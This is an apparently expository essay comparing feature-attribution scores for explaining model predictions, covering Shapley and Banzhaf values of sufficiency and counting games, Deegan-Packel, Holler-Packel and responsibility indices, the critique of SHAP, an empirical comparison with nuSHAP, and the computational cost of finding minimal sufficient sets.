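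Biradar and colleagues had to specify the totals of 3 and 4 in their efficiency axioms. Here the totals follow from the choice of game, since Shapley values always add up to the worth of the full set. The counting game is fairly easy to motivate. Bienvenu and colleagues see the number of minimal sets as a measure of how robust a result is, because a result with many independent justifications can survive the loss of some of them. The size-weighted version is harder to defend on these grounds. It makes a ten-feature explanation worth ten times as much as a one-feature explanation, and the main reason seems to be to cancel the division by ten that follows.

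Responsibility does not fit this pattern, because it takes a maximum where the other scores take a sum. If {1, 2} is the only minimal sufficient set, feature 1 has a responsibility of 1/2, and the same is true if {1, 3} is the only one. With both sets present, an additive score would give feature 1 a total of 1, but its responsibility is still 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues also list responsibility as non-additive. (Their proof adds a game to itself, which doubles the maximum and so does not show the failure, but the claim is correct.)

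### Where the two games disagree

In the sufficiency game, features added after the first minimal sufficient set is complete get no credit. The counting game credits a feature for every minimal sufficient set it completes, however late it is added, so the two games can rank the same features in opposite orders.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, give an example from a small database of recipes. The database implies that a certain sole dish is fish-based, and three minimal sets of facts each establish this: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}. They compute the Shapley values in both games. The table adds the other scores for the same three sets.

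| Score | Facts 1 and 2 | Fact 3 | Facts 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, sufficiency game | 0.243 | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| Banzhaf, sufficiency game | 0.391 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Fact 1 ranks above fact 3 on the first three scores and below it on the last two. In a random order, the pair {1, 2} is complete before either triple about 49% of the time, and facts 1 and 2 split the credit for those cases equally. One of the triples is complete first in the other 51%, but five facts share that credit. Fact 3 gets the largest share, but still less than fact 1 gets from the pair. In the counting game, both triples count in every order, and fact 3 gets a third of the credit for each.

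Both rankings are calculated correctly. Fact 1 is more likely to be the one that first establishes the conclusion, while fact 3 contributes to more of the ways to establish it.

### Weighted sums of minimal supports

Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel belong to the family that Bienvenu and colleagues call weighted sums of minimal supports. They developed it to explain the answers to database queries. The players are the facts in the database, and a minimal support is a smallest set of facts that makes the answer true, the counterpart of a minimal sufficient set. Every member of the family has the form

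score(i) = Σ w(|M|, n), summed over all minimal supports M that contain i,

where n is the number of players and w is a weight function that anyone can choose. A constant weight of 1 gives Holler-Packel, and a weight of 1/|M| gives Deegan-Packel.

The formula carries over to classifiers without change, as Bienvenu and colleagues point out. Their queries are monotone, meaning that extra facts can never make a true answer false. The same holds in a classifier's game because the players are features held at their actual values, and fixing more of them never destroys sufficiency, even though raising a feature's value can easily turn an acceptance into a rejection. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2026) uses a similar device for queries that contain a "not". If the query asks for a recipe with fish but no meat, the absence of meat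 can be a player alongside the presence of fish. In the same way, a feature with the value 0 can be part of a minimal sufficient set.

Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every score in the family is the Shapley value of some game. Their construction generalises the one above. Each minimal support M contributes |M| × w(|M|, n) to the worth of any set that contains it, and the members of M divide that amount equally.

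The theorem also holds for the Banzhaf formula, with different contributions from each support. Moreover, any list of scores, including responsibility, is the Shapley value of the game in which a set is worth the sum of its members' scores. Being a Shapley value therefore does little to justify a score unless somebody would have chosen the underlying game anyway, which is arguably true of the counting game.

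The weight function decides how to trade the size of the sets against their number. Under Deegan-Packel, two sets of size two count for as much as one set of size one, and three count for more. Bienvenu and colleagues also define a weight for each extreme:

- With w = 2^(−|M|n), size always comes first. A set of size two has 2ⁿ times the weight of a set of size three, and a feature is in fewer than 2ⁿ sets altogether, so no number of larger sets can make up for one smaller set.
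- With w = 1 + 2^(−|M|n), number always comes first. The small extra terms add up to less than 1, so they can never make up for a missing set.

The size-first weight never reverses a strict ranking by responsibility, and the number-first weight never reverses a strict ranking by Holler-Packel, but both can break ties. The rejected applicant in the second loan example had the minimal sufficient sets {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. Responsibility and Holler-Packel each gave Age, Credit and Bank equal scores, while both new weights put Age first because its two sets are both of size two.

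### Do Shapley's axioms single out the sufficiency game?

Most earlier work on database queries used the sufficiency game without much discussion. Bienvenu and colleagues call the resulting score the "drastic" Shapley value, because the game's only outcomes are success and failure. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not justify the choice of this game, because it applies only after a game has been chosen. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore ask what each axiom requires of a fact's score under the sufficiency game.

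They accept two of the four Shapley axioms. Interchangeable facts should get equal scores, and irrelevant facts should get 0. They would add that relevant facts should get more than 0.

Bienvenu and colleagues think additivity makes no sense in this setting. If two queries are both true, the sum of their games gives the full database a worth of 2, and no true-or-false query has a game like that. For yes-or-no games, game theorists can replace additivity with the transfer axiom, which Pradeep Dubey introduced in 1975. It requires a player's scores for "f or g" and "f and g" to have the same sum as its scores for f and g. This is enough to restore uniqueness, but Bienvenu and colleagues do not find the axiom obviously desirable.

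They also claim, mistakenly, that all weighted sums satisfy transfer because these sums are Shapley values. Suppose f accepts applicants with good credit, g accepts applicants with a good bank balance, and the applicant has both. Credit's Deegan-Packel score is 1 for f and 0 for g, so transfer requires its scores for "f or g" and "f and g" to total 1 as well. They total 3/2. The score for "f or g" is 1, because {Credit} is a minimal sufficient set, and the score for "f and g" is 1/2, because the only such set is {Credit, Bank}. In the sufficiency game, the corresponding Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, which total 1 as required. Transfer therefore does distinguish the two approaches, and someone who finds it and the other axioms compelling has a reason to prefer the sufficiency game.

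The last axiom is efficiency, which in the sufficiency game fixes the sum of the scores at 1 for every query and database. Bienvenu and colleagues see no good reason for this. Because the sum is fixed, adding a relevant fact affects the scores of all the others.

The effect can change how facts rank, not just rescale their scores uniformly. In one of their examples, a fact belongs to two minimal supports of size three, and a rival fact belongs to one of size three and one of size four. The first fact seems better placed, yet its drastic Shapley value is lower. This is because other supports contain neither fact but overlap with the rest of the first fact's minimal supports. Deleting two facts that share no minimal support with either rival removes these other supports, and the first fact then ranks higher.

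A smaller example has five on/off features, all on, and a classifier whose minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Features 1 and 3 both have a Shapley value of 1/4 in the sufficiency game. If {2, 5}, which contains neither feature, becomes a third minimal sufficient set, the Shapley value of feature 1 drops to 7/60 and that of feature 3 only to 12/60. Their Deegan-Packel scores both stay at 1/2.

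Bienvenu and colleagues worry that non-experts would find such shifts hard to understand, and they may be right. But the shift in the small case makes sense, because feature 5 can now replace feature 1 as a partner for feature 2, while no feature can replace feature 3. The Deegan-Packel score cannot reflect this, since it depends only on the sets that contain the feature. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to say that either approach explains better, but they recommend the weighted sums as simpler to understand and, for many database queries, far easier to compute.

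In place of Shapley's axioms, they propose that, all other things being equal, a fact should score higher if it appears in smaller minimal supports, and also if it appears in more of them. "All other things being equal" is hard to define, and their final definition takes account of how the supports overlap. Many scores meet both conditions, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values of the sufficiency game and every weighted sum whose weights are positive and strictly decrease as the sets get larger. Holler-Packel fails the condition on size because its weight is constant, as its tie between Age and Credit shows.

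### A table of properties

Létoffé and colleagues compared eleven scores on nine properties. The table shows their results for the five scores discussed here, leaving out a property that only requires the total to equal a specified number. They used the normalised versions of Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel.

| Property | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Shapley, sufficiency game | Banzhaf, sufficiency game |
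|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Symmetry | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Additivity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Features that never add anything get 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimal monotonicity (within one problem) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Renaming the classes changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only relevant features get a non-zero score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
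| Same scores from contrastive sets | no | no | no | yes | yes |

They conclude that the Shapley and Banzhaf values of the sufficiency game are the most interesting scores, though they may take a lot of computation. The case for these two is weaker than the column of yeses suggests, because the first four rows test general formulas that accept any characteristic function. For example, Deegan-Packel fails efficiency there, although its normalised scores always total 1 and its raw scores add up to exactly the total required in the counting game.

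The difference in the last row is more substantial. Létoffé and colleagues use a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄)) holds, with all four features on. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Feature 1 is in every sufficient set, so its Holler-Packel share is 1 and it ranks first. It is in only one of the three contrastive sets, so counting those sets instead ranks it joint last, behind feature 2.

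The Shapley values in the sufficiency game are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12 with either family. If features are fixed one at a time and a particular feature makes the fixed set sufficient, then freeing the features in the reverse order first allows the prediction to change when that same feature is freed. All orders are equally likely, so the two events have the same probability.

Responsibility also changes, so the name can refer to two different scores. Létoffé and colleagues point out that the version based on contrastive sets is the one that matches the measure Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman published in 2008. For the successful loan applicant, every feature's smallest contrastive set has three members, so this version gives all four features a score of 1/3. Biradar and colleagues' version gives 1 to Credit and 1/2 to Age.

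### Two meanings of symmetry

Deegan-Packel has a "no" in the symmetry row because the row uses Létoffé and colleagues' definition, under which, for every characteristic function, any two features that add the same amount to every set must get equal scores. Biradar and colleagues prove that the score is symmetric in a different sense, which is that renumbering the features leaves each feature's score unchanged.

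Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, distinguish the two ideas and call the renumbering condition "weak anonymity". Neither idea is simply a weaker form of the other once a score has inputs besides the game. Their example is the Owen value, which applies Shapley's formula first between predefined groups of players and then within them. Renumbering the players leaves each player's score unchanged as long as the groups are renumbered too. But two players who contribute equally can get different scores if they belong to different groups.

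The general Deegan-Packel formula of Létoffé and colleagues also has an extra input. It takes the minimal sufficient sets from the classifier and the worth of each set from a characteristic function, and the two need not match. Their counterexample is a classifier with two features that returns the value of x₁, so the only minimal sufficient set is {1}. They pair it with a game in which a set is worth 1 if it becomes sufficient whichever missing feature is added. {1} and {2} are both worth 1, so the two features are interchangeable in the game. But the formula sums only over {1}, so it gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

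Nobody uses the score with that game. If two features are interchangeable in the sufficiency game, swapping them leaves the family of minimal sufficient sets unchanged, so both appear in the same number of sets of each size and get the same Deegan-Packel score. The same argument works for Holler-Packel and responsibility, so all three scores are symmetric in both senses as they are used in practice.

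### What the 2026 guide covers

Naudot and colleagues wrote their August 2026 guide to help practitioners choose a power index for explaining AI systems. It covers the Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values and a leave-one-out index, which is the worth lost when one player leaves the full set. Each has versions for single features, for groups of features, and for the number of features regardless of which ones they are. None of the indices is based on minimal coalitions, so the guide omits Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and responsibility.

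The guide describes its selection as not exhaustive but covering the main conceptual differences between attribution schemes. That is debatable, given how differently the minimal-coalition scores can rank features. But applying the guide's Shapley formula to the counting game gives the Deegan-Packel score, so the omission is partly of games rather than formulas.

The guide usefully warns that leave-one-out, the simplest index, can give every player 0 even when the game is not trivial. This happens in the loan decision. The applicant has three separate routes to acceptance, so releasing any one feature leaves the others sufficient, and all four features score 0. Naudot and colleagues show that the Shapley and Banzhaf values cannot fail in this way in a monotone game, and the sufficiency game is always monotone.

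## Do these scores correct SHAP, or answer a different question?

SHAP also computes Shapley values, but its game uses average outputs, whereas the sufficiency game uses guarantees. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, with a game that Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used to explain classifiers in 2010.

Any such game has to deal with the features outside the set. A model needs a value for every feature, as Bienvenu and colleagues point out, so nobody can simply run it on half an input. In SHAP's expected-output game, a set is worth the model's average output over all the ways of filling in the missing values:

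v(S) = E[ f(x) | xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S ].

This is the average output over all inputs when no features are fixed and the output for the instance when every feature is fixed, so the SHAP scores add up to the difference between the two. The averages depend on how likely each input is. The examples below treat all inputs as equally likely, as SHAP's critics do.

### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

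In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues use a regression tree (a decision tree that returns numbers) with two on/off features. The output is 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The instance being explained is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

Fixing x₁ guarantees this output but fixing x₂ does not, so the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, which makes x₂ irrelevant.

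| Features held fixed | Possible outputs | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, −1/2, 3/2 | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1, 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ comes first in the random order, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. If it comes after x₂, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The gain and the loss are both 1/4, so they cancel and x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0. If x₂ comes first, it raises the expected output by 1/2, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so its score is 1/4. SHAP thus ranks x₂, which is irrelevant, above x₁, which determines the output.

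x₁ scores exactly zero only when x₂ is on half the time. Otherwise its score is non-zero, but x₂ still scores higher as long as the features are independent and x₁ is sometimes off. If we rank by absolute size instead, x₁ comes first only when x₂ is on more than three-quarters of the time.

The choice of outputs matters too. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a family of such models. For any nonzero α, outputs of 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α in the branch where x₁ = 0 produce scores of 0 for x₁ and α for x₂. (The tree above has α = 1/4.) They say openly that they start from a model in which it is obvious which features matter, then choose the outputs in the branches the instance doesn't reach so that the SHAP scores come out wrong.

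The misranking doesn't need a very contrived model. When x₁ = 0, let d be the amount by which the output falls short of 1 at x₂ = 0, and let e be the same amount at x₂ = 1. The scores are then (d + 3e)/8 for x₁ and (d − e)/8 for x₂. The score for x₂ is larger in absolute value exactly when one of these two outputs is above 1, the other is below 1, and the one at x₂ = 1 is closer to 1. If we drew both outputs independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around 1, this would happen a quarter of the time.

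### Classifiers and smooth models

The critics' first examples were classifiers. In one, x₁ and x₂ are on/off features, and x₃ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The class is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the class is 0, 4 or 7, depending on x₂ and x₃. For the instance (1, 1, 2), the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁, 1/12 for x₂ and −1/2 for x₃, although x₁ is the only relevant feature.

One objection is that these scores come from averaging class labels as if they were numbers. If the classes were "cat", "dog" and "horse", there would be no numbers to average, and a sensible user would apply SHAP to the probability of the predicted class. Doing that here removes the problem. If the output is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for any other, x₁ gets 1/2 and the other features get 0. Marques-Silva and colleagues accept that treating classes as ordered numbers is somewhat artificial, which is one reason they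 turned to regression.

A second objection is that trees jump abruptly from one output to another, while many models in use are continuous. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with a regression model that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a change in the input can alter the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Both features range from 0 to 2, and the instance is again (1, 1). For α = 1/4, their four-part formula simplifies to

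f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1) × s.

The slope s depends on x₂ and on whether x₁ is above or below 1, but it is always positive. The output therefore rises with x₁ at every value of x₂, and it equals 1 exactly when x₁ = 1. The expected outputs are the same four numbers as in the tree, so x₁ again scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4. (Létoffé and colleagues give 1/2 for x₂, which is the score for α = 1/2.) Létoffé and colleagues also report similar failures in differentiable models, so smoothness does not prevent them.

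### The critics change their diagnosis

Criticism of SHAP is older than these examples. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued that using Shapley values to measure feature importance creates mathematical problems, and that the fixes introduce further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. They also doubted that Shapley values suit what people want from an explanation.

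In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that SHAP scores, even when computed exactly, can be non-zero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, and can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A few months later, in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". They suspected that the formula included sets of features that it should have left out.

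In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) narrowed the earlier diagnosis, attributing the problem solely to the characteristic function and not to Shapley's formula. They proposed several replacement functions, some of which fix only part of the problem. Of these, they have since adopted the sufficiency game, and they call its Shapley values "corrected SHAP scores". For the regression tree, these scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

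In the 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues want a characteristic function to have three properties. Renaming the model's outputs should not change the scores, a feature should score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the function should also work for classes that are not numbers. The sufficiency game has all three properties, and the expected-output game has none. Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and responsibility also depend only on which sets are sufficient, and they also give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, so this does not single out the sufficiency game. Marques-Silva and colleagues object that these scores are not Shapley values, but the raw Deegan-Packel score is the Shapley value of the counting game. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest their weighted sums as another way to avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

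The critics still object to the SHAP tool itself. In a July conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with SHAP and two similar tools "a myth". Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP.

### What a SHAP score of zero means

One defence of SHAP appeals to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge the reported limitations but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigor, which answers the point about citations. The discoveries would be better evidence if someone had confirmed them by other means, but even then they would show only that SHAP is often useful,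 and it could still fail on some models.

A better defence is that SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a model prices homes at 2,000 dollars per square metre and uses no other feature, and the average home has 100 square metres. For a home of that size, the expected price is 200,000 dollars whether or not we fix the area, so area gets a SHAP score of 0. By the critics' standard this score is misleading, because area is the only feature in the model and {area} is the only minimal sufficient set. But this home's price equals the average price, so there is no difference for SHAP to divide among the features. For a home of 120 square metres, area would score 40,000 dollars.

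The price model is the simplest case of an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately to the output. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), which discusses a workshop talk critical of explanation methods, says that SHAP provably does the right thing for additive models, but that in complex models the score averages over so much that nothing meaningful remains. The regression tree is a very small example of this. The effect of x₁ depends on x₂, so a single score has to combine a rise of 1/4 with a fall of 1/4.

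A score of zero can mean that a feature never changes the expected output, that its value happens to be average, or that its effects cancel. Štrumbelj and Kononenko read it as "no contribution", according to Létoffé and colleagues, and many users presumably do the same. Shapley's axioms don't justify that reading, because they guarantee a score of 0 to a player who never adds anything but also allow it for a player who sometimes does. The critics' examples refute the common reading. The sufficiency game avoids the problem because adding a feature never lowers a set's worth, so effects cannot cancel.

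The score of 1/4 for x₂ is harder to defend this way. It is correct for what SHAP measures, because someone who knows nothing about x₁ and learns that x₂ = 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 3/4 to 5/4. But it misleads someone who wants to know what to change, since changing x₂ alone doesn't affect this instance's output.

Several researchers outside the dispute treat the choice of game as part of the question. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that each application needs a game function suited to it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They say the choice of value function (another term for the characteristic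 function) is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of SHAP. The conditional version averages over the inputs that are plausible given the fixed features, while the interventional version fills in the other features without regard to the fixed ones. The two agree only if the features are independent. The features are independent in the examples above, so neither version would avoid the problem there.

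### Does the relevance test assume its answer?

The critics say that SHAP misleads and that the corrected scores do not. In the 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as failing to comply with relevance, a property of minimal sufficient sets. A score computed from the sufficient sets can hardly fail to comply, because an irrelevant feature never makes a set sufficient and so gets 0, and a relevant feature makes at least one set sufficient and so gets more than 0. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish that relevance is the right standard, so anyone who rejects the definition can accept the theorem and keep using SHAP.

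The critics have an argument for the standard that does not rest on the definition. In the regression tree, the output stays at 1 as long as x₁ stays at 1, so changing the output requires changing x₁. Most people would say that x₁ explains the output and x₂ does not, even if they had never heard of minimal sufficient sets. The critics also point to adversarial examples, inputs altered in a way that changes a model's prediction. Minimal ones never alter an irrelevant feature. This evidence is not fully independent of the definition, because the features altered in a minimal example form a minimal contrastive set, and the duality already guarantees that such a set contains no irrelevant features. It does show that the same standard serves people who ask why a model made a prediction and people who ask what to change to get a different one.

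Intuition supports the critics less clearly in other cases. For example, Ignatiev and colleagues' three-feature classifier outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds. At (1, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and x₁ is irrelevant to that output.

| Feature | SHAP score | Shapley value, sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/12 | 0 |
| x₂ | −7/24 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | −5/12 | 1/2 |

SHAP gives x₁ a positive score because having it on raises the chance that the output is 1 from 5/8 to 3/4. Suppose an output of 1 means a loan, x₁ is a guarantor, x₂ is a steady job and x₃ is collateral. The applicant has a guarantor but no job and no collateral, and the lender refuses. Her SHAP scores show that the guarantor counted in her favour and the other two features counted against her. The sufficiency game gives the guarantor 0, and it could not show this difference in any case because its scores are never negative. By the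 critics' definition, the guarantor's SHAP score of 1/12 is misleading, but the applicant might well want to know it.

The smaller repair replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the instance's own prediction and 0 otherwise. This corrects the ranking in the regression tree, where x₁ gets a score of 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. But this classifier's outputs are already 0 and 1, so the repair only reverses the signs of the scores, and x₁ keeps a non-zero score.

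For regression models, relevance also depends on how closely the output must match. Létoffé and colleagues allow outputs within a tolerance δ of the instance's output to count as the same, but they require an exact match for the tree. With a tolerance of 1/2, an output of 3/2 counts as the same as 1, so fixing x₂ = 1 is enough to secure the prediction. Both {x₁} and {x₂} become minimal sufficient sets, and the two features tie at 1/2 in the sufficiency game. The same happens if the question is why the output is at least 1. Calling x₂ "manifestly unimportant" is therefore right for the question of why the output is exactly 1, but someone using a regression model may well have a different question.

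On balance, the critics have shown that SHAP scores do not identify which features guarantee a prediction, and that people who use them for that purpose can reach badly wrong conclusions. Scores built on sufficient sets correct this problem for those users. For someone who wants to know why a prediction is higher or lower than average, SHAP scores are relevant, and scores built on sufficient sets answer a different question.

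### Comparing the two tools on real data

Small examples don't show how often the rankings differ in practice. Marques-Silva and colleagues built a tool called nuSHAP, which estimates the Shapley values of the sufficiency game by random sampling, and compared it with SHAP on eleven datasets and five families of models. They explained 50 predictions for each of the ten tabular datasets and 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones, so that neither tool had more information.

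They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, a weighted sum of the share of features that the two top lists have in common at each depth from 1 to 5. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so if the two tools disagree about the top feature, the overlap falls by at least 1/2. The table gives the mean overlap for two versions of the SHAP ranking, one by signed score and one by absolute score. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random rankings.

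| Dataset | Model | Features | Signed SHAP | Absolute SHAP | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
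| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, and the 2026 overview repeats the claim. That fits the results for MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but not the rest of the table. The mean overlap is above chance on every tabular dataset. It is about twice the chance level on iris and mux6, and more than ten times the chance level on spambase, though the chance level there is almost zero.

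They are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1. The reported maxima suggest that this is because the five weights add up to only 31/32. Two identical rankings then score 0.97, or 0.94 on iris, which has only four features. The highest overlaps on iris, mux6 and corral are exactly these values, so for at least one prediction in each dataset the two tools agreed on every rank that the measure covers. The mean overlap on iris is 0.84, close to the maximum possible score of 0.94.

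The low values reflect real disagreement, but not all of it comes from the choice of game. For speed, nuSHAP counts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it, which Marques-Silva and colleagues describe as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". This makes almost no difference on corral and mux6, because there are only 64 possible inputs and the average sample contained nearly all of them. On clean1, about 3,900 samples stood in for every combination of 166 features, so a set can easily pass as sufficient because the sample lacks the input that would contradict it.

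MNIST has the same problem, and its scores may also be too small to estimate reliably. The scores of its 784 pixels add up to 1, so they average about 0.0013, while the settings allow an error of 0.0015 in each estimate. Unless a few pixels score well above the rest, the order of the top five could be mostly noise, so the overlap of 0.00 is weak evidence about SHAP.

The signed ranking also makes SHAP look worse on some datasets. It puts features with large negative scores at the bottom, while nuSHAP has no negative scores and may put the same features at the top. On dna, ranking by absolute value raises the mean overlap from 0.17 to 0.43.

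Even a clean comparison would not show which tool is right. Marques-Silva and colleagues infer from the low overlaps that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all their tests, because they hold that nuSHAP cannot mislead. This argument again assumes that relevance is the right standard. Attribution methods often rank features differently in any case. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

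The overlap does not measure the fault that the critics describe. Two rankings can both place every relevant feature above every irrelevant one and still have a low overlap because they order the relevant features differently. A more direct test would count how often SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on real data. This would require models for which researchers can determine exactly which features are relevant. nuSHAP's estimates are no substitute because, as Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge, they are always 0 for irrelevant features but can also be 0 for relevant ones.

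## How are the scores computed, and at what cost?

Every score based on sufficient sets depends on testing whether fixing a given set of features at the instance's values guarantees the prediction. For the loan decision, we can check this by reading the lender's rule. For a trained model, a program has to look for a counterexample, an input that matches the instance on those features but gets a different class.

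### Finding one minimal sufficient set

Programs usually use a solver for this search. A solver is software that either finds values meeting a list of logical conditions or proves that no such values exist. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the greedy deletion procedure, which tries freeing the features one at a time and uses the solver to look for a counterexample each time. If the solver finds one, the program fixes that feature again. Otherwise the feature stays free.

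With n features, this takes n checks. One pass is enough because a feature that the program could not free earlier cannot be freed later, when fewer features are fixed.

That shortcut no longer works if we accept a high probability in place of a guarantee. Fixing another feature can lower a probability, though it never breaks a guarantee. For the applicant with a guarantor but no job and no collateral, fixing the guarantor lowers the chance of a refusal from 3/8 to 1/4. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding a minimal set for a decision tree is NP-hard when only a high probability is required, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. With the full guarantee, it takes polynomial time.

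### Listing all the sets

The counting scores need the whole family of minimal sufficient sets. Repeating the deletion procedure in different orders would turn up more of them, but the program would not know when to stop. Yu and colleagues use a loop based on MARCO, an algorithm for analysing constraints that cannot all hold together. It exploits the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets:

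```
sufficient = empty list; contrastive = empty list
repeat:
    Y = a minimal hitting set of the sufficient list,
        not already in the contrastive list
    if no such Y exists: stop
    if changing only the features in Y can alter the prediction:
        add Y to the contrastive list
    else:
        X = all features outside Y
        free features of X one at a time, as long as X stays sufficient
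        add X to the sufficient list
```

For the successful loan applicant, suppose that the program always tries to free Age first, then Purpose, Credit and Bank.

| Round | Y | Can changing only Y alter the prediction? | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | No | {Bank}, sufficient |
| 2 | {Bank} | No, her credit score is enough | {Credit}, sufficient |
| 3 | {Credit, Bank} | No, her age and purpose are enough | {Age, Purpose}, sufficient |
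| 4 | {Age, Credit, Bank} | Yes | {Age, Credit, Bank}, contrastive |
| 5 | {Purpose, Credit, Bank} | Yes | {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, contrastive |
| 6 | none left | | |

No set is found twice, because Y shares a feature with every sufficient set already listed, while the new set X shares none with Y. A contrastive Y is always minimal, because any smaller set would have no feature in common with one of the listed sufficient sets. That sufficient set's features would then all stay fixed, so the prediction could not change. When no hitting set remains, both lists are complete.

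The trace takes 14 sufficiency checks, only two fewer than testing every subset of four features. With 50 features, testing every subset would take more than a quadrillion checks, while the loop needs at most 51 for each minimal sufficient set and one for each contrastive set. Finding each Y is a search problem too, and *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) also uses a solver for it.

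Turning the finished list into scores is easy, since one pass through it is enough for the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and responsibility formulas.

### What a single check costs

The amount of computation a check takes depends on the model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) brings together old and new results on several explanation tasks. Its SHAP results assume independent features.

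| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest contrastive set | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-hard |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | #P-hard |

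A coNP-complete check is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still and would not become easy even with an instant solver for every NP problem. #P-hard problems involve counting solutions, which is generally harder than finding one.

In a decision tree, a set of fixed features is sufficient if every path that ends in a different class contradicts at least one of them, so the program only has to check those paths. To find the contrastive sets, it lists the features on which each of these paths disagrees with the instance, then keeps the minimal sets. A prediction therefore has at most as many contrastive sets as the tree has leaves.

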